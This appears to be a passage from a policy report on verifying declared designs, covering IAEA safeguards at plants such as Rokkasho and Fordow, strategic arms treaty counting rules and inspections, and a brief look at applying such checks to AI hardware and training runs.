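# Verifying declared designs: nuclear safeguards, strategic arms treaties and AI systems

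## What it means to verify a declared design

In design verification, a government describes how a plant, weapon or machine is built, and someone else checks the object against the description. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at civilian nuclear plants. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did it for bombers and missile launchers. More recently, researchers have asked whether governments could do something similar for the chips, data centres and software behind artificial intelligence.

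The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan is built to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) recount in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that IAEA inspectors traced and documented the critical pipe runs before the operator permanently closed the plant's radioactive cells. The inspectors could not check everything, so they ranked the plant's features and checked some completely and others by random sampling at a low rate. Inspectors mostly use blueprints, their eyes and a few hand-held instruments, according to Jung, Lebrun and colleagues in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*. They can also use a newer tool, a laser scanner, to build a three-dimensional model of a room and compare it with the operator's drawing.

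A Soviet analyst studying satellite photographs of an American air base in the 1980s had a similar job with less information. From 1982, the US Air Force equipped 98 of its B-52G bombers with a nuclear-armed cruise missile that could fly more than 2,400 kilometres. Other B-52Gs looked much the same from above. According to AirVectors, an enthusiast's aviation site, the Air Force therefore added small extensions called strakelets where the front of the missile carriers' wings met the body, so that observers could identify them.

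In both nuclear safeguards and strategic arms treaties, one party declares a design, and an agency or a rival compares the object with the declaration. This is useful because a design restricts how the object can be used. In a plant that handles plutonium solution, for example, the pipes determine where the solution can go. Nobody can watch everything inside a large plant for decades, but pipes behind thick shielding tend to stay in place, so checking the plant's construction can replace some of the monitoring.

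### Three questions

An inspector who finds that an object matches its drawing has learned less than it may seem. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Is this the declared object?
2. Can it perform the forbidden function?
3. How hard would it be to restore that function?

The strakelet only showed analysts which B-52Gs carried cruise missiles. The small extension did not support the missiles, and leaving it off did not prevent an aircraft from carrying them. American and Soviet negotiators knew this. In the SALT II treaty (1979), the second agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, they accepted a purely external difference for distinguishing missile carriers from other heavy bombers of existing types. Elsewhere they asked for a stricter "functionally related observable difference", meaning a visible feature which indicates that the aircraft cannot do the forbidden job.

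An aircraft that clearly cannot drop bombs today may be able to next month. Governments faced this problem between the world wars, when they tried to limit air forces. An airliner could be exactly what its owner declared, and a factory could still turn it into a bomber. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that British officials in 1921 worried about "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and that the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for much the same reason. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats the difficulty as general, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.

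The airliner lacked a high reversal cost, which is the time, money and visible activity needed to undo a restriction. There is no fixed threshold for how high this cost must be. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that the US government has called a treaty effectively verifiable if the government could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a restriction holds if undoing it takes longer than the other side needs to notice and react. For example, a restriction that takes six months to undo in an open yard may be safe, while one that takes a day to undo in a closed hangar is not.

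### Safeguards at nuclear plants

The legal basis for IAEA inspection is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have made no such promise, which are those five and another five outside the non-proliferation treaties. A member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and describes each facility in the IAEA's design information questionnaire. Inspectors visit to check these declarations.

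The core of the checking is bookkeeping. For a given period and a given part of a plant, inspectors and operators work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect and nobody stole anything, the discrepancy in the books would be zero. It never quite is, and it can arise without cheating. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator of a small German reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe filtered samples before analysing them, so plutonium in undissolved fuel particles was not measured and added to the discrepancy.

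This problem grows with the size of the plant. Karlsruhe handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium. Rokkasho's planned throughput was 800 tonnes a year, which at the same ratio would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A one per cent error in measuring that flow is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Material accounting alone therefore cannot rule out a diversion at a plant this large, so inspectors also rely on other evidence.

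The design provides much of that evidence. The material accounts are reliable only if material passes the points where someone measures it, and a pipe missing from the drawings could let solution bypass a measuring tank. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want lasting records of piping, sampling arrangements and any opening in the shielding through which someone could move nuclear material.

All of this concerns declared facilities. Inspectors have no drawings to check for a facility that the state keeps secret. Baker notes that IAEA inspectors working under comprehensive agreements repeatedly failed to find such sites, although every weapon programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close enough to alarm governments into creating the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect places. Many of their leads come from national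 intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, which is encouraging, though a successful secret programme would not appear in the record.

### Strategic arms treaties

A missile silo poses a different problem from a plutonium tank, because the other side wants to know what is inside but can see only the lid from orbit. Negotiators dealt with this through counting rules, which use observable facts in place of unobservable ones. Under the SALT II treaty, once a party had developed and tested a type of launcher for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), every launcher of that type counted as an ICBM launcher, apart from those for testing and training. Similarly, a single test of a missile type with several independently aimed warheads put all launchers for that type into the stricter category. Each party was to keep its combined total of launchers,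 heavy bombers and long-range air-launched ballistic missiles to 2,400, and to 2,250 from January 1981.

Counting rules provide certainty but sacrifice some accuracy. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so a side could exceed the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a few hundred and still comply.

A government needs observations to apply such rules. Some come from national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and listening equipment operating from outside the other country. The Congressional Research Service points out that both powers would run these systems even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence. On-site inspection, which happens only by agreement, includes visiting teams, permanent observers outside a factory gate and sensors at chosen spots. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the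 parties to SALT II relied on national technical means and did not allow inspectors on each other's territory. They first accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, in a 1987 treaty, and then extended them to long-range weapons.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It never entered into force, though the strakelets show that the US Air Force took at least some of its terms seriously. START I, signed in 1991, introduced detailed data exchanges and inspections and ran until 5 December 2009. START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 US inspections, 17 Russian inspections and more than 1,700 notifications between the two countries in the treaty's first eleven months. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia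 suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

Besides observation, verification requires someone to decide whether an odd photograph or a late notification amounts to a violation. The Congressional Research Service describes that step as political rather than technical.

### The AI terms

Applying this method to AI requires a few terms. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against large amounts of data. Developers train the biggest models on thousands of accelerator chips, processors specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks need. They house these chips in data centres, buildings full of computers with the power and cooling to run them. Inference means running a trained model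 to get answers from it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost.

Chips and data centres are physical things that someone must make, ship and plug in, while model weights are a file that people can copy and alter. Baker focuses on the hardware, specifically on training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips. He gives the example of a rule requiring a developer to stop training a large model once it reaches a set score on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

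### What an inspection gives away

Checking a design is useful, but governments rarely permit it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because monitoring good enough to reassure a rival often reveals other information too. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

They work this out in a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that might respond with force or with arms of its own. Take first a deal without inspectors. In slightly simplified notation, it can hold only if

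δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the arming state gains if it succeeds in arming, compared with getting caught and punished, λ is the chance of success in each period, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the state puts at risk by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. The bracket is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because it succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons or because the other side detects the attempt first, with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

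As a made-up example, suppose λ is 5 per cent and we ignore k, so that δ drops out. The deal then needs a detection chance of about 16 per cent per period if G is four times S, and about 47 per cent if G is ten times S. Satellites and spies may be able to achieve the lower figure but not the higher one.

Inspectors raise τ, which helps. But admitting them may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a fight and worsen those of the inspected state. If that shift is large, the monitoring state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned, so the other state, expecting this, refuses access. For some pairs of rivals, no level of access reveals enough while remaining safe enough.

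Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, which is generous to inspectors. Still, their historical cases fit the argument fairly well. The interwar powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could easily count them. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain in particular did not want foreigners to see how low its war stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

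Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the harshest case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons had good reason to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. But that office also protected his life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman make the stronger claim that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a large conclusion to draw from a counterfactual, and post-war investigators offered a different explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran and other enemies unsure whether he had weapons. The captured recordings, in which he and his officials discuss whether inspections threatened the regime's security, do support the narrower claim that he really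 feared this threat.

Sometimes a cleverer check eases the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors having the same right. The version that worked gave access to a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Rokkasho used a more traditional method. Ehinger and Johnson advise keeping the most sensitive design documents at the plant, in a controlled area under both IAEA and state seals, so that inspectors can consult them but the documents cannot be removed.

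An international agency can also act as an intermediary between two rivals, reporting only whether they are keeping the rules, provided both trust it to keep whatever else it learns secret. Iraq had reason to doubt this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Baker expects users of AI chips to raise the same objection, that inspection would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. He lists developing inspection methods that protect those secrets among the first things to do before any treaty.

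## Declaring a nuclear plant's design and checking what was built

### The legal duty to describe a plant

A state's duty to describe its nuclear plants comes from its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraphs 42 to 48 of the model cover design information.

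For each plant, the state must supply four kinds of information where they apply:

- the plant's general character, purpose, nominal capacity and location;
- its layout, including the main equipment and the form, location and flow of nuclear material;
- the features that affect accounting, containment (the walls, vessels and shielding that hold material in) and surveillance (cameras and other monitors);
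- the operator's procedures for measuring material and taking stock of it.

If the operator plans a change that matters to safeguards, the state has to describe it early enough for the IAEA to adjust its checks.

The model also lists the permitted uses of this information. Inspectors may use it to identify the features that matter for safeguards, divide the plant into accounting areas and choose the points for measuring material. They may also use it to settle how the operator takes stock and keeps records, to plan their own measurements, and to decide where seals and cameras go. These uses all concern planning inspections, and none lets the IAEA approve or refuse a plant, or rule on whether a country needs one.

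Paragraph 48 then allows the IAEA to send inspectors to verify the information, which is the legal basis for design information verification (DIV). In practice, inspectors aim for more than the model agreement's list of purposes suggests. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009), which describes a meeting of American safeguards specialists, many of them former IAEA inspectors, quotes the agency's internal manual. One aim in the manual is to gain assurance that the plant's design suits its declared purpose and that no undeclared activities can take place there. Checking drawings can support the first part of that aim fairly well, but the second part is too ambitious, since people can misuse a plant built exactly as declared.

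Because states worried about their secrets, the model includes three concessions. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises, provided inspectors can examine them there again. It can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the process itself.

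### A questionnaire for a reprocessing plant

States supply most of this information on standard forms, one for each type of plant. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the uranium and plutonium from the waste. The IAEA's *Reprocessing Plants* questionnaire has 39 numbered questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which collects the answers from American operators, estimates that completing it takes 360 hours. The commission gives the same estimate for the enrichment plant form, so the figure is probably rough.

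The first dozen questions cover matters such as the owner, the address and the working hours. The answers to the later questions give inspectors most of the information they need.

| What the operator supplies | Why an inspector wants it |
|---|---|
| Design capacity and expected yearly throughput | A large gap between them is spare capacity, which could process undeclared fuel |
| A diagram of all process stages, stores, and feed, product and waste points | It shows the declared routes for plutonium, which inspectors can then trace in the building |
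| The size, plutonium content and treatment of each waste stream | Someone could send good plutonium out as waste and recover it later |
| The material that normally stays behind in pipes and vessels | Inspectors need to tell material stuck in the plant from material that is missing |
| How staff clean out a vessel and confirm that it is empty | A stocktake is wrong if an "empty" tank still holds solution |
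| The method, accuracy and calibration at each measuring point | This determines how large a loss could pass as measurement error |
| How the operator will remove or disable essential equipment at closure | Inspectors can then confirm that the plant no longer works |

Describing the measuring points takes the most work. For each one, the operator fills in 19 items, from the sampling procedure to the sources of error, so a plant with 50 measuring points would need 950 entries for this question alone.

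Another question asks how the operator combines the individual errors into an overall error for material unaccounted for, the discrepancy in the plant's books. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the errors in opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock have standard deviations of 3, 6, 6 and 3 kilograms of plutonium. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(3² + 6² + 6² + 3²) ≈ 9.5 kilograms.

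Inspectors who tolerate a false alarm in one period out of twenty would then have to ignore any discrepancy below about 16 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would set off the alarm only about one time in five, and a theft would have to reach about 31 kilograms before the chance of detection was 95 per cent. According to Durst and colleagues, the IAEA's goal at plants that handle plutonium is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month with 95 per cent confidence. An operator who wanted to hide a theft would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the plant's measurement errors, so inspectors do not simply accept the stated accuracy of an instrument.

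Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons need a much higher share than most power reactors. In the IAEA's *Isotopic Enrichment Plants* questionnaire, the operator has to state the range of concentrations it expects to produce and the highest concentration the plant could reach from natural uranium. The maximum bears on whether the plant could enrich uranium for weapons. The operator also states the plant's energy consumption, which inspectors can compare with the transformers and cooling equipment on the site. This equipment is hard to hide.

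A completed questionnaire is sensitive because it shows where the plutonium is and how staff move it. The British version, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Reprocessing Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), is marked "highly confidential" and includes a rule that anyone handing it over must get a signature.

### When the description is due

INFCIRC/153 requires design information for a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The actual deadline is in Code 3.1, a provision of the technical annex that each state agrees with the IAEA. Code 3.1 originally required states to supply the information at least 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, called for much earlier notice. Under the revised wording, a state sends preliminary information as soon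 as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and adds detail as the design develops.

Durst and colleagues note that a sensitive plant may take ten years or more to build. Notice of 180 days therefore arrives near the end of construction, when the basements are under concrete and the pipes are behind shielding. The revised rule lets inspectors see the basements and pipes before they are covered.

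The 1992 rule also makes an undeclared building site evidence of a breach as soon as someone can show what the building is for. Under the earlier 180-day rule, a government with a half-built enrichment plant in a tunnel could say that its notice was not yet due.

Iran accepted the revised rule in February 2003, but on 29 March 2007 it informed the IAEA in writing that it would return to the 180-day version. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) rejected this on the ground that the state and the agency agree the annex together, so neither can suspend part of it alone. But the adviser was cautious about how serious the breach was. The agency had accepted the 180-day rule for some 22 years as a fair reading of "as early as possible", so the adviser found it difficult to call Iran's use of it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. More than 60 states with little or no nuclear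 material still had no duty comparable to the revised rule. "Non-compliance" also had no technical definition that would oblige the Board to act. The Board had to judge whether Iran's conduct left the agency unable to verify that nobody had diverted material.

Iran also relied on its return to the old rule to refuse inspectors access to a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that a plant at such an early stage did not justify a visit. The Legal Adviser found this refusal inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Code 3.1 governs when a state sends its drawings, but the right to check those drawings continues at every stage of a plant's life, whether or not the plant holds nuclear material. The refusal also prevented inspectors from confirming that nobody was building a diversion route into the reactor. Inspectors did carry out a DIV at Arak in November 2009.

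On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant at Fordow, about 20 kilometres north of Qom. Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009) reports that they examined every area, photographed the piping, took environmental samples and assessed the plant's configuration and capacity. They found room for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 linked groups, called cascades. Iran had installed mounting pads and many of the pipes but had not yet brought in any centrifuges.

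The Fordow plant matched Iran's description, but the IAEA's confidence in Iran fell. The agency explained in its report that the late disclosure raised the question of whether Iran was hiding other plants. Iran also acknowledged that it could later refit Fordow with more advanced centrifuges, so an accurate description of the building did not establish how much the plant might eventually produce.

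The two sides disagreed about when the project began. Iran said its defence authorities had prepared the site as one of several protected centres, and assigned it to the nuclear programme in the second half of 2007 as a backup in case its main enrichment plant at Natanz was attacked. The IAEA had commercial satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments alleged that design work on the new enrichment plant had started in 2006.

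That difference mattered because of the March 2007 letter. If Iran made the decision in 2006, it broke the revised rule while it still accepted that rule. The images could not settle the question, because they showed excavation but not what Iran planned to build there. The inspectors therefore asked to see the original engineering drawings and to speak to the project manager and the designers. The agency did not need an answer to settle the legal point, because it held that the revised rule had remained in force throughout, which made Iran late even on its own dates.

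The table compares the two deadlines for Fordow, for a power station Iran planned at Darkhovin, and for a reactor Syria built in secret at Dair Alzour. The 180-day dates assume nuclear material would have arrived in the year Iran expected each plant to start.

| Plant | Due under the 1992 rule | Due under the 180-day rule | IAEA first received design information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | Second half of 2007, on Iran's account | Between July 2010 and July 2011 | October 2009 |
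| Darkhovin | When Iran decided to build, which officials had announced by March 2009 | Between July 2014 and July 2015 | September 2009 |
| Dair Alzour | 2001 or earlier | 180 days before the first fuel arrived | 2026 |

By the old rule, Iran gave notice of Fordow early. By the new one, it was about two years late.

Syria's case shows a wider gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), an American think tank, cites intelligence that construction at Dair Alzour began in 2001 and was virtually complete in 2007. Israel bombed the building that September. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA later received an allegation that the building had been a reactor that was not yet operating and had received no nuclear material. A government following the 180-day rule could have come close to finishing such a reactor without having to give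 the IAEA any design information. The agency concluded that Syria should have declared the building, and its Board recorded that conclusion with "serious concern" in a resolution (IAEA, 2011). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Syria supplied the design information in 2026, after a change of government.

### Checking the building against the drawings

Most design checks involve less conflict than these. Durst and colleagues report that the IAEA applied safeguards at 949 facilities and other locations in 2007, including 14 enrichment plants and 8 reprocessing plants. They estimate that about 30 of the 949 were under construction or starting up.

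Inspectors begin by comparing the questionnaire with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and magazine articles, and send any questions to the operator through the national authorities. The IAEA officer responsible for the plant then writes a verification plan, which sets out what inspectors will check at each stage from before construction to decommissioning. The officer also compiles an essential equipment list of the items the plant needs for its declared work, especially those that affect what it can do and how much material it can hold. For a reprocessing plant, the list would include the dissolver.

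On site, inspectors first confirm that they are at the right plant and that it is the right size. They measure the outside with tapes and laser distance meters, and may use satellite positioning for very large buildings. They make a rough estimate of capacity by comparing the floor area with that of similar plants. Inside, they look closely at doorways, pipe trenches, basements and upper floors where an operator could extend the process without declaring it. They count the main vessels, measure them from the outside and follow the pipes between them.

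Inspectors look along the pipes for branches that would let solution bypass a measuring tank. They also check the hatches, ducts and conveyors that someone could use to remove material from the building.

Once the routes are established, inspectors choose where to measure. They divide the plant into material balance areas, each with its own accounts, and select key measurement points where material enters, leaves or accumulates. INFCIRC/153 directs the agency to relate the size of an area to the accuracy of its accounts. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate but require more measurements, because each new boundary adds some. In a large area, inspectors may be unable to distinguish a loss from the combined measurement error.

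Seals and cameras reduce the number of measurements inspectors have to make. If a store has one usable door, a camera and a seal on that door can show that nobody has removed the contents, so inspectors don't need to measure every container again. This works only if inspectors counted the doors correctly during the design check. Once the plant is complete, inspectors review the instruments, seals and cameras together and consider how someone might bypass them.

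### Ten years of checks at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant in Japan shows how much work this can involve. Its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began discussing the project with the IAEA in the late 1980s. In the mid-1990s inspectors examined the first drawings at the company's office in Tokyo, on a secured computer inside an enclosure that both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities had sealed. At that stage they mainly checked whether the drawings were consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity. They also looked for ways someone could remove material, and for places to put cameras and other devices around the fuel pond and the area where the process begins.

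Construction started in 1996. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, and a hidden room under the lowest floor would be very hard to find once the concrete was poured, so inspectors checked the depth of the excavations first. Each stage of construction covered up part of the previous one, so they scheduled their visits around the work. They came about every three months at first, and about once a month when contractors began installing vessels and pipes.

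Until 2002 the inspectors used tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. These were good enough for walls, floors and large openings, but much less suitable for a process cell, which is a shielded room that may contain dense layers of pipework.

The IAEA then introduced a laser scanner that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had developed with the agency. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam around the room and uses the reflections to calculate the distance to each surface. A scan takes less than five minutes and can record dimensions to about a millimetre. Back at their office at the plant, inspectors could compare the scanned vessel sizes and pipe connections with the engineering drawings.

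The comparison still depended on people. The scanner could not capture anything behind a pipe, so inspectors had to scan a crowded cell from several corners and merge the results, which took a lot of time. The images were hard to interpret if inspectors had not noted where the scanner stood. Construction at Rokkasho went on around the clock, and scaffolding or tarpaulins often blocked the view. Inspectors also had to read electrical, mechanical, structural and piping drawings, and many had no training in those kinds of engineering.

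These problems limited how widely the IAEA could use the scanner. By 2009 the agency had three of them, including one kept permanently at Rokkasho. Durst and colleagues estimate that about 40 of the agency's 250 inspectors had trained on the scanner and that about 10 of those had left. They put the price of a newer model at up to $200,000. They recommend buying more scanners, but also spending $100,000 on a year of training in how to read blueprints, a need that cheaper scanners alone would not have met.

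A scan of the outside of a tank also gives no reliable measure of what the tank holds. Inspectors looked inside vessels themselves, with cameras and sketch pads, and watched the operator calibrate the instruments. Calibration produces a curve that converts the level of liquid in a tank into a volume. The amount of plutonium is then

plutonium = volume × concentration,

with the concentration coming from a sample.

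If Rokkasho measured about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year in a tank whose calibration curve read 0.1 per cent too low, its accounts would omit about 8 kilograms a year, about enough for one bomb. Taking more measurements with the same curve would not help, because each would contain the same error. Operators recalibrate every year, but the tanks are difficult to reach once radioactive solution enters the plant, so Durst and colleagues regard the initial calibrations as the most important.

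Sealed cabinets protected the plant's drawings, but the scanner recorded proprietary and sensitive details in nearly photographic quality. The authorities and the operator watched to make sure that nobody took a hard disk back to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, so inspectors did the analysis at the plant. Durst and colleagues think this concern could limit the scanner's use elsewhere.

They nevertheless judge the work at Rokkasho a success, and partly credit how it was organised. The company set up a team with its own manager to coordinate with the inspectors, and lent the IAEA an expert in Vienna who could report when each part of the site was ready. But Japan wanted the checks to succeed, so the record at Rokkasho is good evidence that inspectors can verify a huge plant with the operator's help, and much weaker evidence about what they would find if the operator tried to mislead them.

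### Planning for inspectors before construction

Much of the work at Rokkasho had to be done before concrete or radiation made parts of the plant inaccessible. Safeguards by design is meant to avoid that time pressure by having designers consider inspectors' needs from the beginning, alongside safety and cost. Designers might leave space for a measuring instrument, run cables to the places where cameras will go, or reduce the number of openings in a shielded wall.

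The main saving comes from avoiding rework. Adding a sampling line to a drawing takes some design time, but to fit the same line in a cell that has already held dissolved fuel, the operator may have to stop the process, clean out the equipment and work by remote control. The cost depends on the plant, but lost production alone can make a small change expensive.

Checking a design after construction requires expensive equipment. Before builders pour a wall, an inspector with a tape measure can see whether it will contain a pipe. Afterwards, the agency would need something like ground-penetrating radar. Durst and colleagues estimate that a version suited to design checks would cost between $500,000 and $1 million, and engineers would still have to adapt it to find pipes in concrete. A combined laser scanner and gamma-ray camera, which would look for radioactive material in hidden pipes, would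 cost about $500,000. In a laboratory test, it located a concealed radioactive source one metre long, but a measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours.

These prices are for tools that could serve many plants, so they are not the cost of refitting a single plant. They still show how expensive it can be to recover information that was once available to anyone on the site.

Another reason for the 1992 rule is that the IAEA needs early notice to plan safeguards early. In its report on Fordow, the agency complained that late design information leaves less time for this planning, especially at new plants. An operator who learns what inspectors need only six months before the plant opens can do little except refit it.

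One drawback of planning together is that an operator who helps decide where the cameras go will know which areas they don't cover. Construction also happens in stages, and Durst and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot always tell how the whole safeguards system will fit together until it is finished. The final review, in which inspectors look for ways to defeat the system, is therefore more important when the operator has helped to design it. Equipment also ages during a ten-year project, so INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to re-examine the design information as safeguards technology develops.

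### The plants that nobody declares

All of these checks start from a description the state provides. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had carried out some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

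Better drawings of the declared facilities would not have revealed this, and routine inspections took inspectors only to agreed points within declared plants.

The IAEA's legal mandate was broader than its practice. INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including undeclared material. It also allows special inspections at additional locations if the state's information is inadequate. But to ask for one, the agency needs a reason to doubt the state and an idea of where to look, and checks confined to declared plants seldom provided either.

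Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry. The declaration covers uranium mines, which INFCIRC/153 leaves out, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. It also covers factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment. The state must also describe every building on each nuclear site, whatever the building is for.

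This wider declaration gives inspectors more to compare. For example, a factory that makes thousands of centrifuge parts is hard to explain if the country's only declared enrichment plant is small. Inspectors can also visit more places and take environmental samples there, by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. They normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a building on a declared site, but can give as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site for a DIV or an inspection. Inspectors who come to check one plant's design can therefore also visit other buildings on the site, a power that the inspectors at Tuwaitha had lacked.

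Iran maintained that it was doing no research on reprocessing, but in its 2009 report the IAEA could confirm this for only two sites, because Iran was not implementing the protocol. Inspectors had visited both sites, a research reactor in Tehran and a nearby facility for making medical and industrial isotopes, and found no sign of such work.

The protocol improves the chance of finding a secret plant but does not guarantee it. It applies only in states that accept it, and a state that hides a plant will leave it out of the longer declaration too. Inspectors still need a lead, such as the detailed information the IAEA had from several governments about Fordow. At Dair Alzour, Israeli aircraft had destroyed the building before the agency received the allegation that it was a reactor, and in 2011 the agency could conclude only that this was "very likely".

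The IAEA reached a firmer conclusion in 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, when Syria's new authorities let inspectors visit the site and directed them to a second one. It then established that the former government had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described the reactor as almost complete. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that inspectors also found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods. Syria would have had to declare that uranium under either version of Code 3.1, because safeguards begin once uranium is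 pure enough to make into fuel. Inspectors learned of it about 19 years after the bombing, when the new government disclosed it.

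## Checking again when the plant changes

A design check shows how a plant is built on the day inspectors visit. At Rokkasho that record should stay accurate for years, because radiation keeps people away from most of the pipes. A centrifuge plant is easier to change. Uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, so technicians can work beside the machines and alter the connections between them.

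### Why the same centrifuges can make fuel or weapon material

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, separate slightly from the heavier ones, which contain uranium-238. Because one machine separates so little, operators link many into a cascade, where each stage passes gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next. The same machines can make reactor fuel or material for a weapon, depending on the gas the operator feeds in, how the machines are connected and how often the gas goes through them.

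Most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium comes before the uranium reaches 5 per cent uranium-235, a common level for power-station fuel. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000, and enrichment raises that share by removing the other atoms. If we ignore losses, a plant has to remove 860 of the 1,000 atoms to reach 5 per cent, which leaves 7 atoms of uranium-235 among 140. Removing another 128 raises the share to about 60 per cent, and removing about 4 more raises it to about 90 per cent, the level usually associated with weapons. The number of atoms removed is only a rough guide to the effort.

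An inspector could match every centrifuge in a hall to its drawing and still misjudge what the hall produces, so the declared design of an enrichment plant includes how the operator runs it. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for these plants asks for flowsheets of normal operation and asks whether the operator blends material or feeds it through again. An operator who changes those arrangements has changed the declared design, even without adding a machine.

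### Notice, repeat visits, seals and cameras

A state must report design changes in advance. According to Durst and colleagues, the 1992 decision on early notice also calls on states to send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to modify an existing plant.

Inspectors then repeat the DIV. Durst and colleagues considered it too subjective to compare a plant with paper photographs by eye. They recommended digitising the old Polaroids and using software to compare them with new pictures, and estimated that a trial at three plants would cost $50,000. The laser scanner could already mark in red whatever had changed since the last scan. These tools are good at finding new pipes but don't show what is flowing through existing ones, so inspectors also need samples and measurements.

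Repeat visits work quite well for a reactor. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, required Iran to redesign its reactor at Arak. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2023) records a DIV there two weeks earlier. Inspectors confirmed that the building contained no reactor vessel and that Iran had not gone back to the original design. Installing a reactor vessel is slow, so a visit every few months is probably enough to catch that kind of change.

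Between visits, seals and cameras help the IAEA keep continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what inspectors verified has not changed since.

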